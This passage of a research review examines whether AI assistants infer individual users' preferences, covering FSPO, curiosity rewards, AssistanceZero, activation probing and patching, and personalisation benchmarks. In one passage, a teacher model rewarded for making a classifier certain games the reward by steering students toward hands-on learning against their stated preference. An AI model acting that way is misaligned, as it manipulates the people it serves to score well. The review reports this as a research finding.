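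In an optional step before answering, the model makes its estimate explicit by writing a description of the user based on their choices. Training favours descriptions close to the hidden persona. In one example, the persona is a 53-year-old travel blogger who likes spontaneous adventures and dark humour. The model describes her as a nature-loving person who values human connection and experiences over possessions, which broadly matches the persona but doesn't mention her travel blog.

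Singh and colleagues generated more than a million synthetic preferences in three domains. The broadest, Roleplay, has 1,500 personas, 30 for each combination of age, region and gender, who ask everyday questions such as what to do at the weekend. Personas were often too vague to determine which answer the user would prefer, so a language model picked one at random and added a line to the persona to match. This weakens the link between tastes and demographics. The researchers also regenerated data when users disagreed too much, so that the model could transfer what it learned from one user to the next. But the more users agree, the better a population-average policy does.

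In the main result, GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, was given the persona and preferred FSPO's answers to those of the unpersonalised base model 87 per cent of the time, averaged over the domains. The Roleplay results show why this figure alone doesn't establish that FSPO infers individual preferences.

| System | Win rate against the base model, per cent |
|---|---|
| Base model with a few of the user's choices in its prompt | 63.2 |
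| Model trained on everyone's preferences pooled | 72.4 |
| FSPO with 1 choice from the user | 65.7 |
| FSPO with 2 choices | 69.3 |
| FSPO with 4 choices | 72.1 |
| FSPO with 8 choices | 82.6 |
| FSPO with 8 choices and the description step | 90.3 |
| Base model given the true persona | 90.9 |

The model trained on pooled preferences learns what these users like on average, which is enough to win 72.4 per cent of comparisons. Any training on this kind of data teaches a model what sort of answer the judge tends to favour. So a model can achieve about two thirds of FSPO's margin over 50 per cent without any information about the individual user.

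The remaining third is real, and the rise from 65.7 to 82.6 per cent as the model sees more choices shows that it uses them. But FSPO does worse than the pooled model with one or two choices, and only matches it with four. On average, evidence would never make a Bayes-optimal system do worse, because the system could ignore it. FSPO is therefore some way from optimal when it has seen few choices, as is the case for any assistant with a new user.

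Singh and colleagues also varied the amount of preference data per user. The win rate was 70.1 per cent with a tenth of the data, 69.5 with a quarter, 78.3 with half and 82.6 with all of it. These results help with planning a dataset, but the number of users stayed the same, so they are not evidence for or against the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found when they varied the number of tasks.

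FSPO could be inferring a user's age, region and gender from their choices and serving the group rather than the individual. The Roleplay users are new to the model at test time, but they come from the same combinations of traits as the training users. Singh and colleagues report no wrong-user control, though their dataset is well suited to one because each combination of traits has 30 personas. An evaluator could swap the histories of two users of the same age, region and gender. If the win rate stayed at 82.6 per cent, the model would be using only the group traits, whereas a drop would show that it was using something more personal. Benchmarks that assign preferences at random offer another way to test this.

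The film-review results are weak evidence that FSPO does more than match new users to training users. Each training user has one preference, for reviews that are positive, negative, concise or verbose. Some test users combine two, such as concise and negative, which no training user did. FSPO's win rate was 80.4 per cent for the training users and 73.6 per cent for the combinations, or 92.3 and 84.6 per cent with the description step. A system that could only match would satisfy just one of the two preferences. The evidence is weak because a review that is concise but not negative might still beat the base model's.

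In the human study, 50 people chose between answers to nine questions and then judged answers to eleven new ones. They preferred FSPO's answers 68 per cent of the time over the base model's, and 72 per cent of the time over those of a model fine-tuned on the same dataset without personalisation, which gives the reported figure of about 70 per cent. The researchers kept the answers similar in length and number of viewpoints. Without this control, people's general preference for longer or more direct answers could have decided the result.

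The study did not show participants answers from the model trained on pooled preferences, which was the strongest alternative in simulation and the most important comparison here. It also did not show anyone answers based on another participant's choices. The researchers used each participant's age group, continent and gender to select the questions, so a question about retirement, for example, could itself have been a clue to the participant's group. Participants preferred the personalised answers, but it is unknown how much of the 70 per cent came from their own nine choices.

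A smaller result is more convincing on this point. On PRISM, a dataset of real people's preferences among AI answers, FSPO predicted 82.8 per cent of choices, while a model trained on pooled preferences predicted 61.7 per cent. Unlike the earlier comparison, this one uses the right baseline, and the gap is large. Following the population's average preferences can't explain FSPO's result on real people's choices, though following group averages might explain part of the gap.

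### Paying the model to find out

FSPO is given evidence of a user's preferences, but an assistant in conversation has to draw it out. Wan and colleagues reward a model for doing so. In their main experiment, a simulated lesson, a small language model plays the student and the model being trained plays the teacher. Each student learns best either by listening, for instance to stories, or through hands-on activities.

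The baseline is multi-turn reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on preference judgements scores the whole conversation at the end. In this experiment the score does not depend on the student's learning style, so the teacher has no incentive to discover it, and the baseline did not learn to do so. When its conversations revealed the style, it was mainly because the student had volunteered it.

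The curiosity reward adds a payment after every turn. A separate language model, which training leaves unchanged, reads the conversation and assigns a probability to each style. If $p_t(u^*)$ is the probability it gives to the student's true style after turn $t$, the teacher receives

$$p_{t+1}(u^*) - p_t(u^*).$$

A question that raises this probability from 0.5 to 0.9 gets a reward of 0.4, and small talk afterwards gets none. The rewards over a conversation add up to the final probability minus the initial one, so the teacher can't increase its total by padding the conversation. In a variant that gave the probability itself as the reward at every turn, conversations ran long because each extra turn added more reward.

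Wan and colleagues cite a theorem that rewards of this form leave the best policy unchanged but make it easier to learn. The theorem holds when the rewards cancel out over an episode, apart from a constant. In a conversation that ends, they don't cancel, because the final probability is left over as a bonus. The curiosity reward therefore changes what the teacher is trained to do by rewarding it for uncovering the student's style, which the score at the end never did.

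The new teacher learned to ask about learning style in its first turn. Gemini 1.5 Pro compared pairs of conversations and judged the new teacher's more personalised than the baseline's 75 per cent of the time, but better in general quality only 40 per cent of the time. A version that used the logarithm of the probability did better overall, winning 74 per cent of comparisons on personalisation and 57.5 per cent on quality.

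One variant rewarded the teacher for making the classifier certain, whether or not the classifier was right. The teacher then steered every conversation towards hands-on learning, even with students who had said they preferred stories. It did very well with one type of student and badly with the other. Wan and colleagues call this controlling behaviour, and they conclude that the extra reward has to depend on the user's true type when the main reward ignores it. A simulator can supply the true type, but with real users there is usually nothing to check the estimate against.

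The lesson experiment is limited evidence of individual inference because it has only two kinds of student, both of which appear in training. The result rules out a population-average policy, but a teacher that asks everyone the same opening question and then follows one of two scripts would do as well as one with a general ability to infer preferences. Wan and colleagues also built a harder task, in which an adviser recommends exercise to people with 20 attributes, only five of which matter. A hand-scripted agent succeeded 88 per cent of the time, which shows that the task is solvable but not whether training would produce an agent that can solve it.

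The curiosity reward also has a gap, because it rewards the teacher for informing the classifier without checking that the teacher uses what it has found out. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) measures how far a model can fall short in using what it finds out. It trains language models to imitate a Bayesian agent that asks questions before recommending a film. One trained model succeeded in 8.5 per cent of test episodes, compared with 3.2 per cent before training. When an ideal Bayesian reader made the recommendation from the same questions and answers, success rose to 30.5 per cent. Given the Bayesian agent's better questions and answers, the model still succeeded in 8.5 per cent of episodes, while the ideal reader succeeded in 47.3 per cent. The model had learned to ask useful questions much better than it had learned to use the answers, like the small agents of Kuo and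 colleagues that consulted the oracle and then neglected its answer.

### A building assistant that doesn't know the goal

*AssistanceZero* trains an assistant to predict the user's goal and act on the prediction. It does this in an assistance game, in which a user and an assistant share a reward function that only the user knows. In the Minecraft version, the hidden goal is a house. Both players gain a point whenever either one correctly places or removes a block, and lose one whenever either does so incorrectly. The assistant is a neural network trained only for this game, so it has no knowledge from text. The simulated user is a model based on recordings of human players.

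The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It easily learned to build a house when it could see the goal. With the goal hidden, it built between 0 and 7 per cent of the house, depending on the variant. Early in training, most of the blocks an assistant places are wrong and lose points, so PPO learned to do almost nothing. An assistant can fail in the same way if it stops asking questions before it has learned to use the replies.

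The AssistanceZero algorithm separates prediction from action. One output of its network gives the probability of each type of block at each location, and is trained to match the true house. Another predicts the user's next move. A search procedure then uses both predictions to compare possible plans, and the network learns to imitate the best ones. With the same simulated user, this assistant built 27 per cent of the house, and the user had to place or break 158 blocks instead of 200.

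The researchers think PPO fails because it has to learn both to predict and to act from one noisy score. The result fits what Kuo and colleagues found with much smaller agents, where adding a prediction objective also worked on tasks where reward alone had fallen short.

For comparison, the researchers trained an assistant by imitation, much as companies train chatbots. They first trained a network on 10,000 episodes of simulated players building houses, with the goals removed, and then fine-tuned it to copy an expert human assistant. With the same simulated user, this assistant built about 3 per cent of the house, while AssistanceZero built 26 per cent. The expert took part in only nine recorded episodes, so more demonstrations might have narrowed the gap.

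Real players agreed with the ranking. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when playing alone.

Matching is less likely to explain the results here than in the other three designs, because the houses are new and there are so many possible goals that recalling a complete house from memory would rarely help much. The goal predictor did tend to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently, and the researchers had to add a penalty to limit this. It is harder to rule out that the assistant relies on averages. Houses have a lot in common, and digging out a foundation takes little knowledge of the particular house, so some of the 27 per cent may come from what most houses share. When the assistant corrected the walls that were too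 tall, it was clearly responding to the individual player. An evaluator could measure how much of the help depends on the individual player by showing the assistant the moves of someone who is building a different house.

The researchers suggest using the same approach for chatbots, with one language model playing a user who has a hidden task and another judging whether the assistant completed it. Wang and colleagues built a similar loop at Amazon, but without the goal predictor. A person's preferences have no counterpart to a house's fixed grid of locations, each with a right answer to predict. FSPO's written description of the user is probably the closest equivalent so far.

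It is also unclear how much the finished assistant relies on its prediction of the goal. The prediction shaped the training, because the search depended on it. But the assistant did just as well when the researchers switched off the search after training and let the network choose moves directly. The network may have learned to respond to the player's moves without using the prediction, and only an intervention such as patching could show whether the prediction still affects its choices.

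## Evidence from inside the network: is there a belief about the user, and is it used?

An assistant can give good answers without having estimated what the user wants, so researchers also examine its activations, the numbers a network computes between reading a conversation and answering. "Belief" here means only an internal estimate of the user.

### How a probe and a patch work

A language model passes each token (a word or part of a word) through a stack of layers, 42 of them in Gemma 2 9B. After each layer, the token has a new list of a few thousand numbers, $h$. A linear probe converts that list into probabilities:

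$$\hat p = \operatorname{softmax}(Wh + b).$$

The softmax function makes the results positive and scales them to add up to one. A researcher collects activations from many conversations with users whose preferences are on record, then adjusts $W$ and $b$, without changing the language model, until the probe's probabilities are close to the right ones. The researcher then tests the probe on new conversations.

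A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe decodes, because decoding, as Kuo and colleagues point out, measures only correlation. In the population where 20 per cent of users want detail, the correct posterior for a user who has picked the longer sample three times is 94 per cent. A probe might recover that figure from the activations of an assistant that writes 50 words to everybody. The activations record the three choices, and the probe itself may be converting them into a probability. Alternatively, the network may compute the probability in an early layer but not use it in any later one.

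In a patching experiment, a researcher could take activations from a conversation with someone who wants detail and insert them into a conversation with someone who wants brevity. A longer answer would suggest that the inserted activations affect length, but any large disturbance might change an answer, so the researcher should also try a random vector of the same size. The activations might also encode only a plan to write a long answer, not an estimate of what the user wants. Changing the task can distinguish a plan from an estimate. For instance, an estimate that a traveller dislikes stops should change a recommendation only when the number of stops would decide between the available flights.

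### What each strategy should look like inside

The example of Ruth, who writes formally and wants about 300 words, shows what the four strategies predict. Suppose a researcher probes the assistant after Ruth has made a dozen choices, then patches in activations from another held-out user, who also writes formally but wants 500 words.

| Strategy | What the probe reads for Ruth | Length of her answer after the patch |
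|---|---|---|
| Population-average policy | Possibly her preference, but no answer depends on it | Still 50 words |
| Group-average policy | "Formal writer", unchanged since her first message | Still 600 words |
| Matching to a training user | About 200 words | 600 words, up from 200 |
| Individual inference | About 300 words | About 500 words, up from 300 |

The choice of the other user determines what the swap can show. A casual writer's activations would also change a group-average assistant's answer, so the change would not be evidence of individual inference. A training user's activations would not distinguish matching from individual inference, because either assistant would then write an answer of the length that user prefers. Gibson and colleagues' matching networks responded this way when the researchers swapped in the summary of another chain from the training list.

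A reading of 300 words is not conclusive either, because a matcher that assigns a 75 per cent probability to 200 words and 25 per cent to 600 also has an average estimate of 300. With more evidence, the matcher's estimate would move to 200, while an assistant capable of individual inference would stay near 300 and become more certain. The probe should therefore measure the estimate's spread as well as its average.

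The researcher should also run the same probe on the network as it was before training, because in the experiments on small agents, a flexible translator could recover useful counts even from random networks.

### Four requirements and three versions of Gemma

Tsvilodub and colleagues applied both tools to Qiu and colleagues' flight-recommending models. They compared the original Gemma 2 9B with two trained versions that differ only in their training signal. The Bayes-taught version learned to copy the ideal assistant's guesses, and the oracle-taught version learned from the travellers' true choices.

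They set four increasingly strict requirements for a Bayesian decision maker. It must act as Bayes' rule prescribes, represent the prescribed beliefs, act on those beliefs, and compute its choice from them in the prescribed way. The table gives the main results.

| Measure | Bayes-taught | Oracle-taught | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation matches the ideal assistant's | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.33 for guessing |
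| Distance of the decoded belief from the ideal one (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.62 to 0.77 for a uniform guess |
| Balanced accuracy after injecting the model's own version of a belief | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.50 for never switching |
| Balanced accuracy after injecting the other model's version | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.50 for never switching |
| Exact calculator using the decoded belief matches the ideal assistant | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.84 and 0.69 for the models' own choices |

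The accuracy in the first row measures agreement with the ideal assistant, whether or not the traveller wants the flight. Both trained models also passed some consistency checks. Reordering the first four rounds made no significant difference. Replacing three of the traveller's choices with random ones lowered accuracy, as the researchers had predicted, because the ideal assistant then remains unsure which flight is best.

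The models' mistakes differed more. When the Bayes-taught model chose wrongly, it gave an average probability of 52 per cent to the ideal assistant's second choice and 17 per cent to its last choice. For the oracle-taught model, the figures were 48 and 26 per cent. The Bayes-taught model's uncertainty also tracked the ideal assistant's more closely, with a correlation of 0.61, against 0.30 for the oracle-taught model.

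To look for beliefs, the researchers trained probes to read the probability that the ideal assistant gives to each possible weight on price, stops, duration and departure time. The distance in the table is the KL divergence between the probe's probabilities and the ideal assistant's. In both trained models, the beliefs became readable in layers 15 to 25. In the original Gemma, the probes did little better than a uniform guess, even though it had read the same conversations. If a record of the text were enough for the probes to work out the preferences, they should have succeeded there too, so training evidently added something.

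Yet the model's recommendations were no more accurate in conversations where the decoded belief was more accurate. The model may not use the belief when it makes recommendations, or the errors may arise later, when it compares flights of nearly equal value. The probes could not distinguish between these explanations, so the researchers intervened.

They built a typical activation pattern for each belief, such as a strong wish for few stops, by averaging over the 500 training conversations in which the ideal assistant held that belief most strongly. An average of this kind contains little about any particular flight. They then blended the pattern, $v$, into a new conversation:

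$$h' = 0.5h + 0.5v.$$

The blend covered eight layers, at the token containing the traveller's latest choice and the next 32 tokens. Given the same altered belief, the ideal assistant would switch flights in 31 to 38 per cent of conversations, depending on the belief. Balanced accuracy averages how often the model switched to the same flight as the ideal assistant when it should have switched and how often it kept its recommendation when it should have kept it.

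The Bayes-taught model scored 0.77, and a random vector of the same size barely changed its answers. When an injection failed, the model usually kept its old recommendation rather than switching to a wrong one. Injections in the upper layers did not work, although the probes could still read the belief there. So even when a model uses its belief, probes can read that belief in layers where changing it has no effect.

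### A belief that the recommendations hardly use

A probe can find a belief in a model without showing that the model uses it well. In the oracle-taught model, the probes found a belief about the traveller that was clearly better than a uniform guess. Tsvilodub and colleagues gave this belief to an exact calculator, which works out the expected value of each flight and picks the best. Its picks matched the ideal assistant's 78 per cent of the time, nine percentage points more often than the model's did. The model's activations therefore contained information about the traveller that could have improved its recommendations.

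Injecting a belief, however, hardly affected this model's recommendations. The balanced accuracy of 0.52 (0.54 in the paper's detailed results) is close to that of a model that never switches its recommendation. An evaluator using only a probe would have concluded that this model estimates the traveller's preferences, and might well have assumed that it acts on the estimate.

In the Bayes-taught model, the calculator added only two points, so the model was using the belief recovered by the probes almost as well as possible. Its remaining errors seem to come mostly from the belief itself.

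Exchanging beliefs between the models helps separate the quality of a belief from how well a model uses it. Giving the oracle-taught model the Bayes-taught model's better beliefs raised its balanced accuracy from 0.52 to 0.61, well short of the 0.77 that the Bayes-taught model achieved with them. The oracle-taught model may use the beliefs less well, or the two networks may encode the same belief somewhat differently, so that part of it is lost in the transfer.

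The case against the oracle-taught model has other gaps. The researchers chose the layers and tokens for the injection by testing the Bayes-taught model, so the oracle-taught model might use its belief at other layers or tokens. Some of the nine points may also reflect the model's mistakes in comparing flights, which the calculator doesn't make, rather than a failure to use its belief. And since the model's accuracy is 0.69, twice what guessing would give, it must be using the traveller's choices somehow, perhaps by recommending flights similar to those the traveller chose.

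The oracle-taught model is closer to an ordinary assistant, because developers usually have correct answers to train on but no ideal assistant to imitate. Both models learned by imitation, however, so we don't yet know whether reward from simulated users would lead an assistant to use its beliefs about the user.

Results from other model families are weaker. Injection worked to some extent in the Bayes-taught Llama but had almost no effect in the Bayes-taught Qwen, even though probes could read a belief there. This fits the gap between Qwen's improved recommendations and its poor stated ratings, but Qwen's estimate may also be spread through the network in a way that this kind of injection misses.

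### Why the Bayes-taught model is not called a genuine Bayesian

Tsvilodub and colleagues call the Bayes-taught model "as Bayesian as its beliefs allow", but they do not call it "genuine". Injected beliefs changed many of its recommendations, but less reliably than they would in a fully Bayesian system. The model's beliefs were also imperfect, since even recommendations calculated exactly from them matched the ideal assistant's only 86 per cent of the time.

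It is still unclear how the model gets from belief to choice. The calculator and the exchange of beliefs test this step without following the computation through the network. The belief also isn't located in a single place. In the trials used to choose the settings, replacing activations at 4 tokens after the traveller's choice instead of 32 cut balanced accuracy from 0.83 to 0.60. A change at one token in one layer had no effect.

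The researchers also examined whether the model updates its belief after each choice or considers all the choices together at the end. Bayes' rule gives the same posterior either way. They blocked some of the connections through which later tokens draw on earlier ones, leaving only one of these two routes open. Accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.56 when the model had to pass its conclusions from round to round, but only to 0.68 when it could draw on all the earlier rounds at the end.

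The model therefore seems to rely more on going back over the evidence than on updating a running estimate, although neither fully explains its behavior. A probe can read roughly the right probabilities from the model, but the model may still have no compact belief state.

Under this report's working definition, the Bayes-taught Gemma largely meets the condition on internal estimates. The condition on held-out users remains untested, because the model's training covered every kind of traveller in the test. A stronger test would use a new traveller whose weights fall between the trained values. If the decoded belief settled between those values as evidence accumulated, and injecting that belief produced the right recommendations, it would be much less plausible that the model was matching the traveller to a kind seen in training.

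### Who the user is, or only what they wrote

Most research on how language models represent their users concerns attributes such as age and gender. In an early attempt to put this research to practical use, Chen, Wu and colleagues trained linear probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat, an older Meta chat model (*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, 2024). Their dashboard showed these readings to users, who could edit them to change the model's internal state.

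Viegas (2024), one of the dashboard's creators, asked in a talk whether such probes capture attributes of users or only of their words. When a user writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", the probe predicts that the user is wealthy, but it might have learned only to associate the car's name with wealth.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how far the words alone could explain the results by training simple classifiers on the same conversations. These classifiers used only counts of short sequences of words and letters, with no language model. Only a score above their accuracy is evidence that the language model adds something.

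| Attribute | Word and letter counts | Published probe |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Education | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 |

All four probe scores lie within the floor's margin of error. Language models wrote the conversations to reveal each attribute, so the scores neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user. The floor fell to between 0.76 and 0.90 when classifiers trained on conversations written by GPT-3.5 were tested on ones written by Llama-2-Chat, so some of the cues came from the writing model's style. Probing an assistant trained on simulated users has the same problem if one model plays all the users.

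Some probes pass Garg's check. Some earlier probes trained to separate true from false statements about the sizes of numbers also did so for Spanish–English translations, with 97 per cent accuracy. A classifier using only the wording was at chance on the translations. A researcher could test for preferences in the same way, by training a probe on users who reveal their preferred length by choosing between samples and testing it on users who reveal it by complaining. A probe that still worked would be detecting something more general than the wording of either kind of evidence.

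In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on prompts that began with an explicit cue about the user. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts but only 0.43 on natural conversations. Part of the drop may come from a change in the labels, which for the natural conversations were the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions about the user. Even so, a probe that works on simulated users who state who they are may fail on people who give no such explicit cue.

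Holmov and colleagues proposed a method that jointly learns to read and rewrite the model's beliefs. It compresses the activations from a conversation into 128 numbers, inserts them into a copy of the model that has not seen the conversation, and trains the compression until the copy gives the same answers about the user as the original. Editing these numbers, for example to change the inferred gender, flipped 78 per cent of Llama's answers about the targeted attribute. Editing the raw activations in a similar way flipped 21 per cent, and a random vector flipped 13 per cent.

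The edits were not very selective, since they also flipped 37 per cent of the answers about other attributes. The success rate measures what the model answers when asked about the user, not whether it serves that user differently, but Holmov and colleagues give examples in which an edit changed a film recommendation or the main character of a story.

The 128 numbers were very similar across users. Their average corresponds to a "default user" who is male, European, middle-income and apolitical, although the models assigned most of these attributes with little confidence. A Bayesian assistant would also start from a typical user, so the important questions are how much the estimate changes with evidence from the user and whether the answers change with it.

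A model's statements about its user are an unreliable guide to the belief it uses. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, a 2025 forum post, a small Llama model encoded the user's age but was poor at stating it or adapting to it. Pushing the activations towards the correct age group improved both. *Reading Between the Prompts* reports cases in which OLMo and Gemma adapted their answers to the user's age without mentioning it.

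### Do group cues change the answers?

*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, by Yan, Wu and Le (2026), provides the clearest internal evidence for something like a group-average policy. They wrote pairs of conversations that covered the same topics and ended with the same request for five films. One conversation in each pair contained cues associated with a group, such as a cultural reference or a hobby, but never named the group. They tested nine kinds of cue on five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

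Cues associated with Black users and with children shifted the recommendations in all five models, while cues associated with White users shifted them in none. Cues that moved the activations more in the layers that mattered most also tended to shift the recommendations more, with a correlation of up to 0.87. This relationship was weak where the recommendations hardly changed.

To test whether the recommendations depend on the direction in which a cue moved the activations, the researchers suppressed that direction. In one version of Qwen, for conversations with cues about both race and age, this cut the share of films associated with the cued race by about 13 percentage points. Suppressing a random direction had almost no effect, so the recommendations do depend on the cue's direction. However, the 13-point drop comes from the strongest setting, which multiplies the cue's component by −4.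 This pushes the model the opposite way, so the result overstates the effect of simply removing the component.

Yan and colleagues do not claim that the models infer anyone's identity. A mention of Kwanzaa could lead to films about Black life because the model stays on the topic, without estimating who the user is. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) supports this explanation. It found that models struggle to infer demographic attributes from a conversation's history, and that differences in their answers to high-stakes questions came mainly from the conversation's topic.

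The film experiment also cannot show whether the models would stick to the group's average, because its users never reveal their own taste. A follow-up could have a user with strong group cues reject the first recommendations and ask for something different. If the model followed the group's average, both the internal signal and the films would stay the same, whereas if it inferred the person's taste, the cue would have less and less influence.

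### Representations of preferences

A user's age or gender is at most evidence about their preferences, because two people of the same age can want opposite things. Evidence that a model represents a user's age is therefore only indirectly relevant to whether it represents what that user wants. The travellers in the flight experiment have no demographic attributes, so anything the probes of Tsvilodub and colleagues detected was about preferences.

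When users are described in more detail, patterns in a model's activations that look like tastes can instead be patterns of language. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) examined a recommender that works from written user profiles. The profiles' activations formed clear groups, and editing a profile moved its activations smoothly in a consistent direction. However, when the researchers labelled 1,500 users by the genre they had reviewed most, the groups matched the genres no better than chance. The adjusted Rand index was 0.0008, where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is chance. Romance readers made up 46 to 59 per cent of every group, close to their 53 per cent share of all users.

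The groups reflected how the profiles were worded, so finding that users fall into clear groups is poor evidence that a model has sorted them by what they want. The activations could still contain information about taste, because a probe trained specifically on the genres might find some that automatic grouping misses.

A direct test would adapt the history swap suggested for FSPO by swapping activations instead of histories. A researcher would patch the model's activations from one user's conversation into a conversation with another user who shares the first user's demographic attributes, tone and topic but wants something different, then check which user the answer suits better.

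## Behavioural tests on simulated users not seen in training

Probing and patching require access to a network's activations, which most outside evaluators don't have. These evaluators can still test how well an assistant serves simulated users it did not train on. The conclusions they can draw from a good result depend on how those users differ from the ones in training.

Take again the training population in which 80 users want about 50 words, 12 want 200 and 8 want 600, and in which most formal writers want 600. A test can be new in at least five ways:

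| What is new | Example | Strategies that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | A training user who wants 600 words asks about a new subject | Population average |
| The user, but not the type | A new formal writer wants 600 words | Population average |
| The combination of traits | A new user wants 200 words and a blunt tone, and no training user wanted both | Population average, matching to one training user |
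| The link between cue and preference | A formal writer wants 200 words | Population average, group average |
| The preference itself | Ruth writes formally and wants 300 words | All except individual inference |

An assistant could pass either of the first two tests by matching or by using a group average. An assistant that serves one remembered user's preferences would fail on a new combination of traits, but one that reads each trait from a separate cue could still pass. In a test with a misleading cue, the evaluator also has to choose a simulated user whose preference differs from the majority's. For example, if users overall want 50 words on average, an assistant that uses the population average would perfectly serve a formal writer who wants 50 words, even though one that uses the average for formal writers would fail.

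Published tests use "unseen" in several of these senses. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) compares ways of training a proactive assistant in "seen and unseen activity contexts", so it tests new situations rather than new people. *HyperHarness* (2026) uses a stricter split, which groups users by their histories and keeps whole groups out of training. It trains a system to write a harness for each user, which is the software around a language model that, among other things, selects which parts of the user's history to use. On two of three benchmarks, the trained system beat every alternative on the held-out groups, by up to 6.0 and 4.2 points. On the third, which also required transfer to a new domain, it did worse than a baseline that simply gave the model a long history. Holding out whole groups makes test users less likely to closely match training users, but a held-out group can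 still share many individual preferences with the training groups.

### Preferences assigned at random

In *APM*, the benchmark that assigns preferences at random, each simulated user has attributes that show in their writing, such as enthusiasm or anxiety. A language-model judge scores each answer on ten principles, such as how persuasive, casual or gentle it is. A hidden random matrix $C$ connects the two:

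$$p_u = C a_u, \qquad r = \sum_j p_{u,j}\, J_j(y).$$

The vector $a_u$ has one entry for each of ten attributes, which is +1 if the user's writing shows the attribute, −1 if it shows the opposite, and 0 otherwise. $p_u$ records how much the user likes or dislikes each principle. $J_j(y)$ is the judge's score for answer $y$ on principle $j$, and $r$ is the reward.

In the main experiments, each user has one attribute, and the matrix $C$ links each attribute to one principle with a random sign. For example, enthusiastic users might want persuasive answers in one run and answers that avoid being gentle in the next. The system is not given the attributes or $C$. It receives two prompts in the user's style, and during training it can obtain the score that any of 4,000 training users would give any candidate answer. The researchers then test it on 1,000 new users.

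Suppose a policy ignores the user and always gives the answer $y_0$. Its expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \sum_{j,i} \mathbb{E}[C_{ji}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[a_{u,i}\,J_j(y_0)\big] = 0.$$

The expectation splits into two factors because the program draws $C$ independently of the user, the prompt and the answer. The first factor is zero because each entry of $C$ is as likely to be positive as negative. If the judge overrates elaborate answers, this bias is rewarded under half the mappings and penalised under the other half. The expectation is an average over mappings, so a single run can still land above or below zero, and the researchers average ten runs.

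The same argument applies to any policy whose answers are independent of $C$, even if the policy takes the user into account. For example, an assistant that guesses from experience that anxious people want gentle answers also averages zero. To do better, it needs feedback from training users who share the same mapping.

This zero point is useful because a familiar tone can easily raise a language-model judge's marks for personalisation. The researchers told Qwen-3.5-27B to write as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about the user. The average mark for personalisation rose from 1.90 to 8.89 out of 10, even though the mark for overall quality fell from 8.06 to 6.46. With a judge that had a description of the user, the personalisation mark rose by less but still more than doubled. When the researchers instead scored the ten principles and reversed the scale at random, the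 average changed only from 5.52 to 5.42. Part of a win rate such as FSPO's could therefore come from answers that only sound personalised.

The benchmark compares three kinds of method. Routing trains a classifier to predict the user's strongest preference from their prompts, then turns the prediction into an instruction such as "be persuasive". Retrieval finds the three most similar training users and shows the model their preferred answers, or summaries of what they like. The third kind turns the user's prompts into a learned vector that steers the model. The table shows each method's ratio of wins to losses against the unpersonalised answer.

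| Method | Wins per loss, Qwen-3.5-27B | Wins per loss, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| Retrieval, example answers | 1.17 | 0.99 |
| Retrieval, summaries | 1.16 | 0.98 |
| Learned vector | – | 1.00 |
| Routing | 1.79 | 1.40 |
| Instruction from the true preference | 2.88 | 1.64 |

On the larger model, routing raised the average score by 1.11, compared with 0.26 for the next-best method. Routing won 1.79 comparisons for every one it lost, or 64 per cent of those that had a winner. Even an instruction based on the user's true strongest preference won only 74 per cent, partly because many questions leave little room for style.

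However, the new users are new only in the second sense in the table of tests. Each user has one of ten attributes in one of two directions, so there are only 20 types of user, and the 4,000 training users include about 200 of each. Users of the same type all want the same thing, and a test user's history contains only their prompts, not their reactions to answers. The best policy is therefore to recognise the user's type and serve that type's preference, which is a group-average policy. *APM* removes the advantage of stereotypes learned from text, but it rewards the system for learning new ones from the training users.

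Increasing the number of training users from 500 to 4,000 raised routing's ratio from 1.23 to 1.79. The number of types stayed at 20, so this improvement is not evidence about the task-diversity threshold.

Either of two changes would make the benchmark a test of individual inference. The program could draw a new matrix for every user and add some of that user's choices between answers to the history. Writing style would then carry no information about preferences, so the system would have to use the choices. Alternatively, the program could give each user two attributes and keep some pairs out of training. The existing two-attribute version keeps no pairs out of training, and it has only 180 possible combinations, so 4,000 training users cover each about 22 times.

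### Giving the system another user's history

If a system's answers don't get worse in a wrong-user control, it was not using anything specific to the user. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) shows that the cause is less certain when the answers do get worse.

A small trained add-on network compresses six of a person's past articles into eight vectors. A language model with fixed weights uses these vectors to sort a new article into one of 15 news categories. The data come from an established benchmark rather than from simulated users, but the control works the same way.

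The model was right 79.4 per cent of the time with the person's own history and 69.2 per cent with a random person's. A model trained without any history scored 77.1 per cent, so the person's own history added only 2.3 points. The gap of about ten points is not strong evidence of personalisation, because most of it arose from histories about the wrong subjects lowering accuracy. When the researchers supplied only the category labels of the past articles, the gap was still 86 per cent as large.

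A wrong history can also make predictions worse when a system does infer preferences, because the system confidently infers the wrong person's preferences. The network of Rabinowitz and colleagues likewise predicted worse with another agent's history than with none. To find out what a person's own history contributes, an evaluator needs to replace it with histories that share some of its content. Romanova and colleagues used histories from similar people, and artificial histories that combined articles by several other people. They also trained more models on half the people and tested them on both halves. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell when they replaced the person's own history.

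| Replacement | People seen in training | Unseen people |
|---|---|---|
| A random person's history | 11.0 | 7.9 |
| No history | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| A similar person's history | 3.2 | 0.65 |
| Articles by several people, matched on category and content | −0.1 | −0.4 |

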